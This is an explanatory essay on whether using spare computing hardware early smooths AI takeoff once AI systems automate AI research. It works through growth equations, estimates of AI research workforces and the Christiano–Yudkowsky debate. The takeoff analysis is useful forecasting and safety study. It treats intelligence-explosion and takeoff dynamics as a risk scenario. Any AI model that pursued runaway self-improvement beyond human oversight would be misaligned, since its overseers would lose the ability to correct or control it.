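# Does using up spare computing hardware early still smooth AI takeoff once AI automates AI research?

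## What is the argument for spending the hardware overhang, and what is the objection?

A hardware overhang (or compute overhang) is computing hardware that exists, or that a developer could quickly buy, but that nobody yet uses for the most capable AI systems. Some people argue for building such systems early because scaling up now leaves little idle hardware for a sudden scale-up later, which should make AI progress smoother in the years when it is most dangerous. Critics reply that once AI systems take over AI research, better software can speed up progress on the same chips, and using up today's spare chips does little to prevent that.

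### Hardware, software and takeoff

To train a modern AI model, developers use thousands of specialised chips to process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers are good. Running a copy of the finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight. If that is right, the training chips could afterwards run some 1,250 copies at once. How much this matters depends largely on whether the copies can do research.

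Models improve for two reasons. Developers use more hardware, and they find better algorithms, a loose word for any change in methods, data or code that gets more capability from the same chips. Researchers often combine the two in a single quantity, effective compute, which, as Epoch AI explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is a product:

effective compute = gain in software efficiency × training compute

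A lab that trains on ten times as many chips, with algorithms that need a tenth of the computation for the same result, has a hundred times the effective compute. Multiplying the two gains is too simple, as Epoch AI admits, because it assumes an algorithm's gain is the same at every scale, but it is still the usual starting point. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that hardware and software each account for about half of recent progress.

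Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who hope for a smooth takeoff may want no sudden jumps from one system to the next, a transition that lasts a long time, or progress that does not speed up. A takeoff can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, the ability of the best AI system, on some agreed measure, might double in twelve months, then again in six, then in three, and so on. No step would be larger than a doubling, but infinitely many doublings would fit within two years. It is clearest to use "smooth" for the absence of large sudden jumps and "slow" for long duration.

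Forecasters have often said "slow takeoff" when they meant a smooth one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time than a sudden one, because AI tools help build more AI throughout. In a sudden takeoff, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end.

### The case for using the chips early

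In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's name for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or late (short or long "timelines") and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Short timelines would make it easier for labs to coordinate, and would slow the takeoff by leaving a smaller compute overhang. A slower takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

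The overhang gets half a sentence there, without explanation. Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz, who did not work at OpenAI, rebuilt the reasoning behind it in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Their version has four steps:

1. A slow takeoff without jumps is safer than a fast one with jumps. Safety work and regulation have to keep up with capabilities, and a jump can carry capabilities past both. Researchers also hope to use each generation of models to make the next one safe, which is likelier to work if the generations are close together.
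2. Such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Only a handful of labs now have to coordinate, and the hardware overhang is plausibly smaller today than it will be. A new chip technology or a rush of capital could suddenly enlarge the supply. A moratorium on large training runs would enlarge the overhang directly.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to something they can see, and the public can get used to it.
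4. People can in fact get through an early, gradual takeoff safely.

Hadshar and Lintz conclude that a leading lab might do well to "use up all of the available overhang", even though AGI would then arrive sooner. They do not fully accept the argument, but wanted to give critics its best version. It depends heavily on the third step, because early scaling shortens the time before AGI as well as lengthening the takeoff. If it brings AGI forward by a year and lengthens the takeoff by six months, the gain offsets the loss only if a month of takeoff is worth at least two months of the time before AGI.

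Idle chips might cause a jump because a developer could put them to use all at once. Suppose there are a million chips suitable for frontier AI. A developer using 10,000 of them could in principle take over the rest and scale up a hundredfold overnight, while one already using half could only double. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that leading labs could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two. At that rate, a hundredfold increase is nearly three years' growth, and a doubling is about five months'. Once the idle chips are gone, a developer can grow only as fast as factories deliver new ones. The hope, as *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* describes it, is that AI "remains compute constrained so progress is as smooth as possible".

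"Overnight" is an exaggeration, though. Larger stocks of hardware take longer to assemble, as Epoch AI points out, and investors who are unsure of their returns will not pay for one enormous leap. Labs also learn from each training run. Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In one, a lab catches up with where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old rate, so a year's pause delays progress by a year. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and notes that a training run with 10^28 arithmetic operations would go better if the lab had done one with 10^27 a year earlier. The closer reality is to the second model, the lower the risk that idle chips cause a jump, and the weaker the argument for using them early.

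The argument also depends on when powerful AI arrives. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes a ramp-up phase, when spending on the largest training runs is still climbing, from a later phase, when the leading developer already spends as much as it is willing to and training runs grow mainly because chips get cheaper. Early scaling can smooth the takeoff if AI able to transform society arrives after the ramp-up. If it arrives during the ramp-up, developers can still spend much more either way, and early scaling mostly makes that AI arrive sooner. Gloor thought that relying on the argument required more confidence in a late arrival than the evidence justified.

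The core idea predates OpenAI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the claim that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI within decades. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), describes two cases. If the software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little hardware for extra copies. Hardware growth will then determine how fast AI advances. If the software is hard to write, hardware keeps improving while researchers work on it, and when they succeed they can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Sandberg concluded that a late but smooth takeoff is hard to argue for coherently.

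The argument for spending the overhang is not a reason to manufacture more chips. When Sam Altman set out to raise money for chip-making, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* argued that new factories would enlarge the overhang he had warned about. The author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. The criticism is fair but incomplete. Chips that go straight into frontier AI never sit idle, so they don't form an overhang in the sense of the million-chip example, although they do give the eventual takeoff more hardware to run on.

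The worry about idle hardware still shapes policy. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. Leicht contrasts this with "pacing", in which governments or labs choose a speed of progress and adjust it.

### Idle chips or undiscovered algorithms

Early readers of Altman's essay disagreed about what "compute overhang" meant. One thought his claim was backwards, because spending on AI had years of growth ahead. If AGI came very soon, a great deal of hardware would still be available, and the overhang would be large. Another thought Altman had a delay in mind. If work on AGI were put off for ten years, chips might improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader accepted this but asked for clearer language, because a "ten-year timeline" could mean either ten years of steady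 work or ten years of no progress followed by a quick success, and only the second builds up this kind of overhang.

Both were talking about hardware that nobody is using, but "overhang" also came up in a different sense in the same exchange. The first AGI will probably run on inefficient algorithms, and better designs, which AI could help to find, would need far less hardware for the same ability. The overhang in this sense is the gap between the hardware the inefficient system uses and what an efficient one would need, and it exists even if every chip is in use. "Algorithmic overhang" is the better name for this sense, meaning software improvements that existing hardware would support but that nobody has yet found or applied.

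It is doubtful that an earlier AGI would leave less of such a gap, though the reader who raised this sense thought it straightforward. An earlier AGI would follow fewer years of human research, so more of the available improvements may be left for automated researchers to find. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs. In its short-timeline scenario, developers can shrink one only by enlarging the others.

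### The objection in premises

Altman's essay already contained the seed of the objection. AGI that could accelerate its own progress, OpenAI warned there, might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and even a transition with a slow start would probably go fast in its final stages. Idle chips play no part in that warning. Spelled out, the objection runs:

1. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, further acceleration comes mainly from software.
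2. Software gains do not need new hardware. Developers can find them and apply them on the chips they already have.
3. Automated researchers produce these gains quickly, and each gain makes the researchers more capable or cheaper to run, so the next one comes sooner.
4. Therefore, closing the hardware gap beforehand leaves the main source of suddenness in place.

If the premises hold in full, the result is a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating on its own with a fixed amount of hardware. The objection would also hold if a burst of software progress lasted only a year, because that would still be sudden enough.

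Sandberg's 2010 summary supports both sides of the question of whether software would lead. In its account of an early takeoff, hardware growth limits everything after the first human-level AI, which the objection denies. But Sandberg also observed that software improvements often seem to bring bigger jumps in AI performance than hardware improvements do. More recently, Parrack (2026) argues for the importance of hardware in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, on the grounds that more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. On this view, a country or company with more chips gains a growing speed advantage as AI improves, so hardware still helps drive acceleration after AI research is automated.

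The claim that software gains need no new hardware has drawn the most specific disagreement. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Epoch AI expects that slower growth in labs' hardware would make it harder to run experiments and find new algorithms. Stein-Perlman adds that some algorithmic improvements only become possible, or only become the best choice, at larger scale. If that is common, scaling up early also uses up part of the algorithmic overhang, because it brings some discoveries forward into the period when humans still do the research. Defenders of the objection can answer that the hardware in place when AI automates AI research will already be enormous, and that what matters is how much additional hardware the experiments require.

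The philosopher Thorstad (2024) finds little support for the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis that self-improving AI systems would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans at an accelerating rate. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten, because some research steps must wait for earlier results. Extra copies of an AI system face the same limit unless each copy also works much faster than a person. Davidson and Houlden treat the speed of improvement as a quantitative question. Their model requires estimates of the initial boost from automated research, the returns to further research, the diminishing value of parallel workers and how far software is from its limits.

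Even if all three premises hold, how much the conclusion matters depends on the size of the software burst. If, in the million-chip example, automated research makes software a hundred times more efficient within a few months, a developer that had used 1% of the chips could raise its effective compute 10,000-fold, and one that had used half could raise it 200-fold. Early scaling makes the possible jump fifty times smaller, but what remains comes almost entirely from software. If software becomes only three times more efficient, the jumps are 300-fold and sixfold, and early scaling has removed most of the danger.

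That arithmetic holds the software gain constant regardless of how much hardware the developer already uses, but the gain may not be constant. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, more investment in a short-timeline scenario can greatly increase the top speed of takeoff, partly because developers can run more AI researchers when it begins. A lab that buys and fills its data centres early to avoid leaving chips idle may also be increasing the number of AI researchers it can run.

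## What does the stock of hardware do once AI does the research?

How much adding AI researchers speeds up progress depends on how well they work in parallel and how quickly they run out of easy ideas. Economists have an equation for this that they wrote for human researchers, but it can include chips with one substitution.

### From human researchers to chips

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe how research turns into technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI:

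dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency, meaning the useful work a chip does when it runs the best available algorithms, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Below 1 they make less than that, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
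- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more each advance slows down the next.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, δ L^λ A^(−β). If λ is 0.6, ten times as many researchers make efficiency grow about four times as fast. If β is 0.4, then once software is ten times as efficient, the same researchers improve it at about 40% of the earlier rate. Growth therefore keeps slowing under a fixed human staff, and labs have to hire to keep up the pace. If the staff grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

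Now let AI systems do all the research. Ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers, and so can algorithms that need a tenth of the computation. Research labour is then the number of chips, C, multiplied by software efficiency:

L = C·A

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count AI researchers in much the same way, as efficiency times the chips available for running models, divided by the computing cost of one researcher. Putting C·A in place of L gives

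dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Better software now pulls in two directions. It lets the same chips run more researchers, which raises growth, and it leaves fewer easy ideas, which lowers growth. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers win and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The condition λ > β is the same as r > 1, and C does not appear in it.

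The stock of chips, C, sets the speed. Having ten times as many chips multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ at every level of software, so the lab goes through the same series of improvements in less time. The size of the stock doesn't determine whether growth fades or explodes, though a small stock can make an explosion much slower.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the same division of roles in a more detailed model. The model has two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, one on how fast AI researchers become cheaper to run and one on how fast AI takes over further research tasks. The size of the chip stock doesn't appear in either condition.

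Here r always means λ/β, as in most of the literature. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Both pass 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable.

According to Ord, Ray Solomonoff used this substitution in 1985 to describe AI researchers speeding up Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, and Hans Moravec later did the same. The current version instead holds hardware fixed, because Ord and Tadepalli both assume that chip supplies will grow too slowly to matter much during a rapid burst of software progress.

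### A worked example

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.5. Tadepalli estimates that research labour at frontier labs grows by 0.86 log points a year (a little under 2.4-fold), based mostly on headcounts since ChatGPT. Software would then grow by 1.5 × 0.86 = 1.29 log points a year, or about 3.6-fold. Suppose AI takes over all the research when the AI workforce equals the human one it replaces, so that software growth starts at 1.29, and the lab gets no more chips.

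Growth then accelerates, and the equation reaches infinity after a finite time:

1 ÷ ((λ − β) × starting growth) = 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1.29) ≈ 3.9 years

With ten times the chips, growth starts 10^0.6, or about four, times as fast, and the 3.9 years shrink to one.

If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, then r is 0.8. The starting growth stays the same for comparison. Ten times as many chips speed up progress by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Progress slows over time with either number of chips. The table shows software's growth rate in log points a year. A dash means the equation has already diverged.

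| Time since automation | r = 1.5 | r = 1.5, ten times the chips | r = 0.8 | r = 0.8, ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.3 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 2.7 | – | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | – | – | 0.9 | 1.4 |

In the r = 0.8 case, the bigger lab's software grows 2.5 times as fast as the smaller lab's at first, but only about 1.7 times as fast after four years. The bigger lab's growth slows more because, by any given date, it has used up more of the easy ideas. It still reaches every level of software in 40% of the time the smaller lab needs.

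Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects software to become infinitely good on a particular date. He treats the date at which the equation diverges as a sign that something missing from it must take over before then. Software may approach a limit, or each round of improvement may need some minimum time. The curve could still be roughly right well before the divergence. In the r = 1.5 case with the original chips, software would be about 1,700 times as efficient after three years, compared with about 50 times if growth had stayed at 1.29.

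These values of λ and β are only illustrations, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

### People, and better researchers

L = C·A assumes that AI can do all of the research. As long as some tasks still need people, extra chips can increase research output only up to a limit. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. At the baseline value of 0.61, a lab that has automated half its tasks could do at most about six times as much research as its human staff could alone, even with unlimited chips. At 90% automation, the limit is about 370 times. If these estimates are even roughly right, idle chips are a modest danger when AI does half the tasks and a much larger one when it does nearly all of them.

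The equation also includes the number of researchers but not how good they are. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Tadepalli lets quantity make up for quality within a single research task, but finds this implausible for AI research as a whole. The standard equation implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

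Hardware may matter differently if research depends on the quality of AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider a case in which every software gain makes training more efficient, so that a fixed stock of chips produces a more capable system instead of more copies. If the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, the equation is unchanged. They call this assumption potentially questionable. A great researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case chips used for training would contribute more to research than the equation implies.

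### What early scaling changes

Using up the overhang can change when AI takes over the research, how many chips exist at that point, and how many more a developer can add afterwards. Arguments about early scaling often go wrong because they cover only one of these effects.

More chips make the automation of AI research arrive earlier, because a lab that trains on more chips can reach a given ability with less efficient software and so needs fewer years of human research first. The worked example therefore somewhat overstates the effect of extra chips, because it gives the lab with ten times the chips equally good software at the start. Suppose instead that automation requires a fixed amount of effective compute, and that training and running models become more efficient at the same rate. The lab with ten times the chips then reaches that amount with software a tenth as efficient. It can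 run no more AI researchers than the other lab could at that point, but they have more easy ideas left to find. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, its software grows about 2.5 times as fast as the other lab's, rather than four times as fast.

Early scaling could leave the world with either fewer or more chips when AI research is automated. If a developer only uses existing chips sooner, automation arrives when factories have had less time to make new ones. Suppose the world's supply doubles every year and early scaling brings automation forward by two years. The world then has a quarter of the chips it would have had, and for the same software, research that uses all of them runs about 2.3 times slower (4^0.6). This slowdown is the strongest support the equation gives to early scaling, though factories make up the difference within two years. But if revenue from early products pays for additional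 factories, the world could have more chips at automation than it would have had otherwise.

Using spare chips early leaves less room to add more once AI does the research, which is the effect supporters have in mind. In the example with a million suitable chips, a developer that is using 10,000 of them when AI takes over the research could seize the rest and make its research about 16 times faster (100^0.6). A developer already using half could speed up its research by a factor of only about 1.5. But once both are using all million chips, and have equally good software, their research runs at the same speed. Early scaling therefore makes takeoff smoother by removing the sudden jump, but it doesn't slow the research that follows.

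How much the later chips matter depends on r. Software progress accelerates without them if r is above 1, but if r is below 1, progress on a fixed stock fades and only new chips can keep it going. If the stock grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at r/(1−r) times that rate. With r at 0.8 the multiple is four, so a chip stock that doubles every year would eventually support four doublings of software efficiency a year. That is extremely fast, but it depends on factories and construction crews, so slowing chip deliveries would slow software too. The case for using up the overhang is therefore much stronger when r is below 1, because a developer with no idle chips to seize would depend on new ones.

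### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

In early 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise as much as $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Critics thought this contradicted his earlier warning about the overhang, because more chips would bring AGI sooner and speed up whatever came after it.

Speeding up AI now makes takeoff more gradual only if something else holds AI back in the meantime. Some readers defended the plan by saying that any acceleration now has this effect, but a critic showed otherwise with two thought experiments. If a century of scientific and economic progress happened overnight, AGI might arrive the next day, and nobody would call that a slow takeoff. If everyone on Earth slept for 20 years and then resumed their work, everything would happen 20 years later but no faster. Most people who expect AGI to come from scaling up current methods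 think the constraint on AI is largely the supply of chips, which a chip factory would increase.

A defender who worked on AI hardware had a better argument. If investors ignored AI for 20 years while chips kept halving in price every two or three years, computing that once cost $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion. General-purpose chips would be everywhere, and the first group to find the right algorithm could expand almost without limit. New AI chips, by contrast, go straight into data centres, where developers can see what each increase in scale does. They also suit today's large neural networks and might run a radically different kind of AI badly. The critic doubted the last point, because factory owners will make whatever sells, and a glut of specialised chips would push other factories towards general ones.

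In the equation, the new chips are part of C when AI takes over the research, even if they never sit idle. With λ at 0.6, ten times as many chips would make automated research about four times faster. The critic therefore has the better case about the danger the objection raises, a burst of software progress after automation.

Building chip factories before AGI would make more hardware available during a software burst lasting a year or two, even if investors pour trillions into chips as soon as AGI exists. Chan and colleagues point out that better software can go back into the research process almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually wait on years of manufacturing and construction. Most of the chips ordered after AGI would therefore arrive too late for the burst, while chips from factories that Altman's investors paid for years earlier would already be running. The defender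 could reply that the early factories only spread out an increase that was coming anyway, but that would be a good reply only if factories were quick to build.

OpenAI has kept adding hardware since then. It leased a ten-gigawatt data centre campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). It has also discussed putting about 300 megawatts of self-designed chips into a data centre leased from the same company, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy Data Center*. In October 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would direct its robotics programme at building data centres (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman: self-replicating data centres are ‘within grasp’*). If robots could build them quickly, C would no longer be roughly constant during a takeoff. Using up today's idle chips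 would then give even less protection, because AI could help produce new ones.

### Why the chips are not used up

"Spending" the overhang is a slightly misleading phrase, because a chip that trained a model last month can do something else this month.

The most important reason is that a developer already using every chip it can get can still expand its AI research workforce through efficiency gains. In L = C·A, any increase in A raises L even when C is fixed. Tadepalli compares these gains to population growth, since they let more AI researchers run on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that efficiency gains at the current pace would expand a fully automated research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

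Developers can also move chips from one job to another. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used about 44% of it to run models and the rest for training and experiments. If OpenAI had switched everything to running AI researchers, it could have run 2.3 times as many as on the 44% alone. With λ at 0.6, research would go about 1.6 times faster if the researchers could manage without experiments. They probably could not, so the real gain would be smaller. Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, and does not show whether a shortage of chips for training or experiments would stop the acceleration.

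The chips that serve customers are a larger reserve, and they make up most of the chips that run models today. If a lab used a tenth of its chips for its own research and moved the other nine-tenths over, it would have ten times as many AI researchers without buying anything. In the r = 1.5 example, this takes the lab from the first column of the table to the second. The lab would have to give up a lot of revenue, which is a real obstacle, but it wouldn't have to wait for new chips to be made. A lab that fills its data centres with paying work has no idle chips, so it has fully followed the argument for early scaling, but it has also built up a stock of hardware that it can switch to AI research at short notice.

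The numbers involved are large. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level in AI research at running costs like today's. Frontier companies employ thousands. The calculation starts from tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write:

- OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10^13 tokens a day.
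- In one set of tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which stands in for a researcher's working day.
- Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers.

Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

Chan and colleagues took this method from Epoch AI, which estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Most of the uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a day of human work, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. The first, based on the speed of human thought, gives about 240,000 tokens per working day and a workforce of about 80 million. The second, based on the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, gives 800,000 to 8 million tokens per day and a workforce of 2.4 million to 24 million. An older method,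 which divides the available computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers.

These estimates don't mean that OpenAI could have replaced millions of people in 2025. Epoch AI was counting workers for tasks that AI could already do, and there were many it could not do at all. The estimate for researchers also depends heavily on how much computation each AI researcher needs. The first AI system that can match a top researcher may need far more than today's models. But if it needed 100 times as much, the central estimate of 20 million would still leave 200,000 researchers.

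A workforce of 20 million would be several thousand times larger than the human one. Taken literally, the equation with λ at 0.6 implies that even a thousandfold increase would make research about 60 times faster, far above the starting growth in the worked example. That figure deserves little trust, because economists have tested equations of this kind only on growth of a few percent a year, as Chan and colleagues point out, and some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers are available. A lab is also unlikely to gain all these researchers at once, since AI takes over research a few tasks at a time. Still, the worked example's assumption that the AI workforce would start out no larger than the human one looks cautious, given the hardware that labs already have.

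## Does smooth progress before automation predict smooth progress after it?

In the growth equation, steady hiring produces steady progress whatever the returns to research effort are. Smooth progress before automation is therefore little evidence about whether progress will accelerate once AI does the research. Many people still expect a smooth transition because AI will probably take over research gradually, with weak AI researchers arriving before strong ones.

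### What steady hiring hides

In the earlier worked example, research labour grew by 0.86 log points a year and r was 1.5, so software grew by 1.29 log points a year. If r were 0.8, the same labour growth would give only 0.69, or about a doubling every year. In both cases, software progress is a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Then AI takes over all the research, under the same assumptions. Within two years, growth more than doubles if r is 1.5 and falls to about 0.6 if r is 0.8. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the shape of the earlier lines.

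The lines are straight because feedback in human research smooths out surprises. Suppose a lucky breakthrough doubles software efficiency, with β at 0.4 and λ at 0.6. Before automation, the lab has used up some easy ideas but has no more researchers, so growth drops by about a quarter. As hiring continues, growth recovers about half of the shortfall every 16 months. After automation, the same breakthrough also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the feedback amplifies the surprise and growth rises by about 15%.

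Two labs with the same record of software progress before automation could even follow opposite paths after it. A lab with r at 0.8 would also improve its software by 1.29 log points a year if its research staff grew fivefold a year instead of 2.4-fold. An observer has to know how fast each lab hired to tell them apart. Tadepalli shows that if research labour and technology both grow at constant rates, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli's estimate of r is barely above 1, with a wide margin of error.

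This ratio is much more informative than smoothness, but it describes only the period when it was measured. Ord points out that whether growth diverges depends on returns at every future level of technology, so measurements over a limited range can't establish or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve's shape. Today's returns are some evidence for acceleration if they are above 1 and against it if they are below 1. The record also comes from years when labs kept adding hardware, so it isn't direct evidence of what happens when they stop.

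Human population grew smoothly, but its past growth rate was a misleading guide to its later growth. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a doubling time of 1,100 years starting from about 200 million people, then 660 years, 140, 60 and 40. More people meant more farmers and also more people with ideas about farming, so each doubling could come faster than the last without a sudden jump in population. Someone in 1760 who assumed the next doubling would take as long as the last would have expected 660 years, but it took 140.

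Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale, so anyone arguing that "AI capability" has risen smoothly needs to specify the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord notes that the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Software efficiency is less ambiguous than intelligence because it has a natural unit, the computation needed for a given result.

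### The case for continuity

The best-known argument for a smooth transition comes from *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, and the slightly worse AI will already transform the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the essay revisited some older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson and added new ones.

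Christiano called this a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would therefore reach roughly 19% a year before it reached 100%. This is mostly a claim about smoothness, since the whole transition could still finish within a decade.

Investors' incentives are one reason to expect smooth progress after automation. If someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because the investor would have earned enormous profits during those six months. This reasoning also suggests that large stocks of idle chips are unlikely to last, because somebody would profit from using them.

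Another reason to expect smooth progress is that AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can. Usefulness should therefore rise more evenly than a trait that nobody selects for, which can change abruptly. People who expect a sudden takeoff often point out that humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful at science or engineering.

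Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, responds to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that every powerful technology has precursors but denies that a precursor with 95% of the ideas has 10% of the impact. He argues that no earlier company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon now has 10% of its market value, and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little that was new compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also argues that evolution produced humans with a small change to an ape's brain, so at least one small change has had enormous effects, whatever evolution was selecting for.

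On AI research specifically, Christiano's point about developers' aims seems stronger. Labs want AI that can do research and train it to write code and run experiments, so they are unlikely to produce that ability by accident, as evolution did with science. But they could still stumble on a more general ability that improves research along with everything else. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, think people might "fumble their way" to AI with dramatic abilities before it does much to improve itself. In that case, neither the returns to software research nor the stock of idle chips would give much warning of the jump.

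The weakest part of the continuity argument is timing. Christiano wrote that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that this gives the order of events but not the interval between them. The interval could be five years or five days, and the conclusion follows only if it is closer to five years.

Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases k new ones on average. A small design change that raises k from 0.999 to 1.001 changes the result after 10,000 generations from almost no neutrons to about 22,000 times the starting number.

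The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is right about the eventual outcome but misleading about speed. Ten thousand neutron generations go by quickly because each lasts a small fraction of a second, but 10,000 generations of AI models would take 5,000 years at two a year. Similarly, crossing the threshold at r = 1 changes the eventual outcome but doesn't cause a jump by itself. With β at 0.4 and the usual 0.86 of labour growth before automation, software would grow by about 0.88 log points a year five years after automation if r were 1.01, and by about 0.84 if r were 0.99. The first case diverges, but only after nearly 300 years. For takeoff to be sudden, r has to be well above 1, or AI has to go from doing little of the research to doing nearly all of it in a short time.

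### When AI takes over one task at a time

Tadepalli's model of complementary research tasks can quantify gradual automation. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. AI and human labour are interchangeable within an automated task, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The lab assigns people and chips to tasks to get as much research done as possible.

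If L is the human staff, total research can never exceed

L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

however many AI researchers the lab runs. The reason is easiest to see when σ is close to 0, so that research goes only as fast as its slowest task. Once AI does half the tasks, the lab can move all its people to the other half. Each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, and research doubles. At 90% automation, the whole staff works on a tenth of the tasks, and research is ten times what it was.

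The amount of AI labour also limits research. Research can't exceed L + X, where L is human labour and X is AI labour, both measured in human researchers. If AI labour equals the human staff, automating more than half the tasks adds nothing, because the lab has too few AI workers to spread across them. The table shows how much research a lab can do compared with its human staff alone. Its last column combines both limits.

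| Tasks automated | σ near 0, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, AI labour 100 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 68 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 | 101 |

If λ is 0.6, the values in the column where σ is near 0 would speed up software progress by factors of about 1.5, 4 and 16, holding the level of software fixed.

Suppose the automated share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, with σ near 0 and plenty of AI labour. Research capacity doubles in the first five years, growing about 15% a year. Extrapolating that growth would put capacity at about four times its starting level near the end of the tenth year. It would actually reach ten times its starting level after nine years and 100 times eleven months later, even though the automated share rose at a constant rate throughout.

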